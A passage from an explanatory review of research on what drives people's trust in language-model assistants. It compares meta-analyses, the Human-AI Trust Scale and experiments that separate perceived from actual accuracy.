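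Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because colours marked which problems belonged together. A user of an ordinary assistant has to work out alone whether a question about a lease belongs with questions about contracts, summaries or arithmetic.

Showing people that an assistant can do several things does not necessarily make them trust it more. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed an AI assistant beside a Reddit post and had 270 US Reddit users rate the assistant. For some participants, it only summarized the post, and for others it also labelled the topic and checked facts. Those who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent or trust it more. The participants had not seen the assistant's track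 record, so a longer list of functions gave them little reason to expect that it would do any of them well.

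## What reviews and pooled analyses of generative AI report

Experiments on trust in language models usually test one assistant on one kind of task, so their results may not hold elsewhere. Reviews and meta-analyses published since 2023 cover far more people, countries and uses. But most combine language models with older chatbots or other kinds of AI, and many are more about people's willingness to use a system than their trust in it. As of December 2026, no meta-analysis appears to estimate how the actual accuracy of language-model assistants affects trust in them.

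### Adoption, acceptance and trust

The meta-analysis most clearly about a language-model assistant examines adoption. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 studies of ChatGPT with more than 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. It used the technology acceptance model, a 1980s theory in which people's attitude to a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they believe it is, and their intention to use it depends on that attitude. People who enjoyed ChatGPT, found it credible or felt that others wanted them to use it tended to rate it as more useful and easier to use. These beliefs were associated with better attitudes to ChatGPT and stronger intentions to use it.

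Intention to use an assistant is a poor measure of trust in it. A student may ask ChatGPT for essay topics every day without believing the facts it gives. In Carro's experiment on agreement, some participants kept following a model whose answers they called unreliable.

Rahman, Chew and Khandakar (2026) reviewed 53 empirical studies in *Trust and Distrust in Educational Generative Artificial Intelligence* and found that research on education also largely treats trust as a step towards adoption. The studies often describe distrust only as low trust, although a student can value an assistant's explanations and still doubt its references. Rahman and colleagues propose asking when learners' confidence matches the system's reliability, which would require researchers to measure reliability as well as opinions.

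In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies of how readily people accept AI in place of a human. The studies included more than 119,000 people and covered forecasting algorithms as well as chatbots. Li, Lai and Wang distinguish two ways of seeing AI. People who see it as a tool weigh benefits such as accuracy against drawbacks, while people who see it as an agent, which acts partly on its own, also respond to social qualities. Acceptance depended on the AI's capability, role, scope of expertise and human likeness. Overall, people were slightly reluctant to accept AI, but this reluctance declined over time.

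Their measure of acceptance covers both favourable beliefs about an AI's capability and reliability and decisions to use it. Trusting attitudes and behaviour often differ, so an average over both could hide a factor that changes people's stated views of AI but not their use of it.

Studies that do measure trust often measure different things. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 journal articles, published before December 2023, that used multi-item questionnaires. Definitions and questionnaires varied widely, although researchers generally chose questions that suited the kind of trust they meant, whether a judgement of competence or a feeling. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) found similar inconsistencies in 40 articles.

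Aquilino and colleagues suggest choosing a questionnaire partly by how human-like the system is. A questionnaire for a conversational assistant would therefore need questions about feelings as well as competence. Their review excluded conference papers, where human-computer interaction researchers publish many of their experiments. It also covers only self-reported trust, not whether people rely on the system.

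### Pooled estimates for AI assistants

*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the older meta-analyses. It pooled 106 effect sizes from 65 articles, with 44,803 participants, on assistants that converse in text or speech. Its search covered work published between 2015 and July 2024, so its average covers older chatbots and voice assistants as well as language models.

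Trust correlated most strongly with social influence (other people's opinions, .45), social presence (the sense of being with someone, .44), product performance (.43) and perceived usefulness (.42). These four figures are too close together to rank. The correlations were weaker for ease of use (.32) and human likeness (.28), and perceived risk correlated negatively with trust (−.34).

Performance was more strongly correlated with trust than human likeness was, as in the older findings, only for assistants put to practical use. In practical settings such as health care and finance, the correlation with trust was .58 for performance and .16 for human likeness. For assistants used mainly for pleasure, among which Zhang and colleagues count retail and household assistants, the figures were .29 and .35.

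The correlation between performance and trust was also higher in Eastern cultures (.49) than in Western ones (.23). The gap was even larger for perceived usefulness, at .69 and .23. But *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026), which pooled 40 publications on AI chatbots up to December 2024, found a stronger effect of usefulness on trust in Western cultures. The two analyses agree only that human likeness is more closely related to trust in Eastern cultures. "Eastern" groups China, Japan and India together, so the disagreement may come from which countries and products each analysis included.

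Some of the pooled correlations are also approximations. Many studies report only a coefficient β from a statistical model with several predictors, which Zhang and colleagues converted with the formula

r = .98β + .05

for values of β that are zero or above. A β of .30 becomes an r of about .34. But β shows how a predictor is related to trust when the other predictors in the model stay constant, so it can change when a researcher adds another question to the survey. Two studies with the same underlying correlation could enter the meta-analysis with different values.

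### Why perceived performance predicts trust

Suppose 100 tenants ask the same assistant about the same lease clause, and all get the same wrong answer. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who found the answer clear and friendly rate the assistant as useful and trustworthy, while those who found it cold and long-winded rate it low on both. Perceived usefulness will correlate strongly with trust, although the answer was equally wrong for everyone.

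Accuracy cannot explain this correlation, because it is the same for every tenant. Surveys of ChatGPT users are much like this. Some respondents get better answers than others, because they ask different questions and may use different versions. But they are all rating much the same product, so much of the variation in their ratings must come from what they expected, what they noticed and how much they like new technology.

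A general impression of the assistant could by itself produce a sizable correlation between rated usefulness and trust. To use invented values, if respondents' general impression correlates at .70 with their usefulness ratings and .60 with their trust, and the two ratings have nothing else in common, they will correlate at .70 × .60, or .42, the same as the pooled figure for usefulness. If the general impression correlates at only .10 with accuracy, then accuracy and trust will correlate at .10 × .60, or .06. The pooled figure is therefore compatible with a very small effect of accuracy on trust, but doesn't prove that the effect is small.

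A fluent assistant that gives wrong answers with plausible references could still score well on survey measures of credibility, usefulness and trust. One of the main predictors in the ChatGPT meta-analysis is "device credibility", which is how trustworthy and accurate people think a system's output is. Santini and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can gain credibility by giving accurate information, but also by communicating in a polished way and referring to sources. In experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate, and even random citations raised trust.

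In a survey of students, Bouyzourn and Birch found that ratings of seven qualities, including ChatGPT's expertise, ease of use and reputation, together explained 44 percent of the variation in overall trust. Because the students rated both the qualities and their trust, the figure shows how well some of their opinions predict another, not how much trust depends on how good ChatGPT is.

The direction of influence is uncertain too. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies in a structural equation model, which estimates a proposed chain of influences from correlations. In this chain, perceived usefulness and expected performance affect trust and attitudes, which affect people's intention to use AI. Santini and colleagues instead put credibility before usefulness. Data collected at one time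 can fit either order.

Pooled rankings also depend on how analysts label the predictors. Aquilino and colleagues describe a study that classed perceived competence as one of a chatbot's human-like attributes. Of the three attributes tested, competence had the largest effect on trust. Gupta and Chauhan likewise treat intelligence as a human-like feature. Another analyst could reasonably class competence and intelligence as performance, which would make performance look more important and human likeness less important.

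Users' opinions can still be informative. A programmer who rates an assistant as useful, for example, may have run its code hundreds of times. Researchers could separate such informed ratings from general impressions by collecting respondents' conversations and asking experts to mark the answers. They could then check whether people who received more correct answers also reported more trust.

### Reasons people give for trusting AI

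People often mention performance when they explain their trust in generative AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample of the posts, and language models classified the rest. Competence, reliability and familiarity were the most common themes, and personal experience was the most common reason for trust or distrust.

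These posts show what people believe they are judging, but using an assistant does not always show people how accurate it is. In one example of a trusting post, the user praises ChatGPT for explaining technical subjects as if to a medieval noble, which sounds more like enjoyment than a judgment of accuracy. In the examples of distrust, users complain that GPT-4 was slow, returned an error or ignored instructions, all of which they can see immediately. A user who believes a confident false statement might never post about it, because they see nothing to complain about.

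*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a language model's competence and warmth, which gives better evidence of cause. Trust differed nearly four times as much between the lowest and highest levels of competence as between the lowest and highest levels of warmth. Most of the effect of competence came between the lowest and middle levels, and raising competence from the middle to the highest level added little.

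The reported values of d for competence are .62 for the first step and .72 for the whole range. Each is the test statistic t divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, so they are not directly comparable with a d from two separate groups. The same calculation gives .17 to .19 for warmth. Competence clearly had the larger effect, which agrees with the surveys, but "competence" is broader than accuracy. The small gain at the top of the range also suggests that people may respond more to an obviously poor assistant than to the difference between a good and a very good one.

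### Explanations and manner

Other meta-analyses examine features that can raise trust whether or not a system is right. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produced its output. The studies mainly concerned AI that classifies or predicts, such as decision trees and neural networks.

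The result may not apply in the same way to language models. A decision tree's explanation can show the actual rules that led to a decision, while a language model's explanation is more text from the same model. Atf and Lewis note that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Explanations from the fictional assistant Theta made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. A positive correlation with trust doesn't show whether explanations help people recognize good answers or make every answer more persuasive.

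In a meta-analysis of conversational agents in health care, Qin et al. (2025) found that an agent's communication competence improved users' evaluations of it. Few of the studies measured health outcomes, so the pooled results are much stronger evidence of how people rated the agents than of whether the agents helped them.

Human likeness has had more attention than accuracy. In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human likeness and trust. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a large meta-analysis limited to experiments with text-based chatbots, draws on 800 effect sizes and includes trust among its outcomes. No comparable meta-analysis exists for experiments that vary whether a language model's answers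 are right.

### The Human-AI Trust Scale

In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the Human-AI Trust Scale to measure trust based on an assistant's manner as well as its performance. If people trust an assistant partly for its manner, a questionnaire about performance alone will miss some of their trust. The researchers began with 72 statements from existing questionnaires and interviews with users. After surveying 1,546 adults in China and the United States, they kept 22 statements, which fell into four factors, or groups of statements that people tend to answer similarly. A second survey of 1,426 other adults in the same countries supported the four factors.

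| Factor | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable" |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | The AI would not knowingly hurt the respondent's organization |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" |

Affective and competence trust correlated at .59, so they shared about 35 percent of their variation (.59²). Someone's opinion of an assistant's competence therefore only partly predicts how attached they feel to it.

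Sun and colleagues also sorted the second group of respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 54 percent, had high trust of every kind and saw little risk. Another 6 percent trusted AI's competence but felt no emotional closeness to it, and 4 percent had high trust of every kind but still saw considerable risk. A questionnaire that covered only trust in competence would count all three groups, about 63 percent of users, as having high trust. But the groups might behave very differently when an assistant gives advice about a divorce or asks for private information.

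The separate factors fit Glikson and Woolley's account, in which the strongest predictor depends on the kind of trust a questionnaire measures. A scale that measures only whether people find a machine reliable and good at its job could miss an increase in affective trust after a developer makes an assistant warmer.

The new scale also has weaknesses. One affective statement is about liking to chat with AI to relax, which someone could agree with without trusting AI with anything important. One competence statement is about speed. In the first survey, the largest factor accounted for 41 percent of the variation in answers and the other three together for only 15 percent, so answers to many of the statements may partly reflect a general liking or dislike of AI.

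Some statements also worked differently in the two countries, so comparing their average scores is risky. The surveys did not measure the accuracy of the answers people had received, so a high score for competence trust shows only that someone believes an assistant is reliable.

### Older and newer estimates compared

The table lists the pooled estimates beside results from single experiments on language models. Where possible, differences between groups are converted into correlations with the formula for two equal groups. "Not separated" means the pooled estimate combines different kinds of study. Yu's figures are adjusted correlations (ρ), so they are slightly high compared with the rest.

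| Source | Predictor | Relation with trust or belief | Manipulated or perceived | Feedback given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments | Robot performance | .33 | Manipulated | Not separated |
| Yu, experiments | AI performance | .15 | Manipulated | Not separated |
| Yu, correlational studies | AI performance | .36 | Mostly perceived | Not separated |
| Yu | Perceived ability | .70 | Perceived | Not separated |
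| Zhang and colleagues | Product performance | .43 | Not separated | Not separated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Usefulness | .42 | Perceived | Not separated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human likeness | .28 | Not separated | Not separated |
| Warren and colleagues, first rating | Correct answer | .04 | Manipulated | No |
| Warren and colleagues, second rating | Correct answer | .70 | Manipulated | Yes |
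| Shekar and colleagues | Accurate medical answer | .10 | Manipulated | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer explanation | Higher confidence in the answer | Manipulated | No |
| Warren and colleagues, first rating | High confidence shown | 0.15 points higher perceived accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) | Manipulated | No |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like design | No consistent effect | Manipulated | No |
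| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Support instead of criticism | .15 | Manipulated | No |

Perceived ability correlates with trust at .70, and perceived usefulness at .42. The estimates for manipulated accuracy without feedback are .04 and .10. These results are compatible because perceived and actual performance are different variables. The screenshot experiment, where the estimate rose from .04 to .70, provides the clearest comparison in the table because the same people rated the same answers before and after learning which answers were correct.

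The rows for surface cues are harder to compare with those for accuracy because the estimates come from different tasks and questionnaires, and the figure for support may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. A small gap between two rows therefore means little.

### Which claims the surveys can test

Pooled survey correlations for performance and usefulness support the claim that people who believe a conversational assistant is capable also trust it more. The experiment on competence and warmth suggests that this relation is at least partly causal.

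Surveys only partly test the claim that performance matters more than a machine's other attributes, because they can compare only the qualities that researchers ask about. Zhang and colleagues found that performance had a higher correlation than human likeness but about the same correlation as social presence. Their seven predictors did not include fluency, length, expressed confidence or agreement. Someone who rates an assistant highly for performance may be responding to any of these, so an effect attributed to performance could come from one of them instead.

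Surveys that never measure reliability can't test whether greater actual reliability raises trust. A meta-analysis could test this by pooling experiments that randomly vary whether a language model is right. It would need to record whether participants in each experiment learned whether the answer was right, could check it themselves or already knew the subject. It would also need separate averages for experiments with and without feedback, since a single average of .04 and .70 would describe neither situation.
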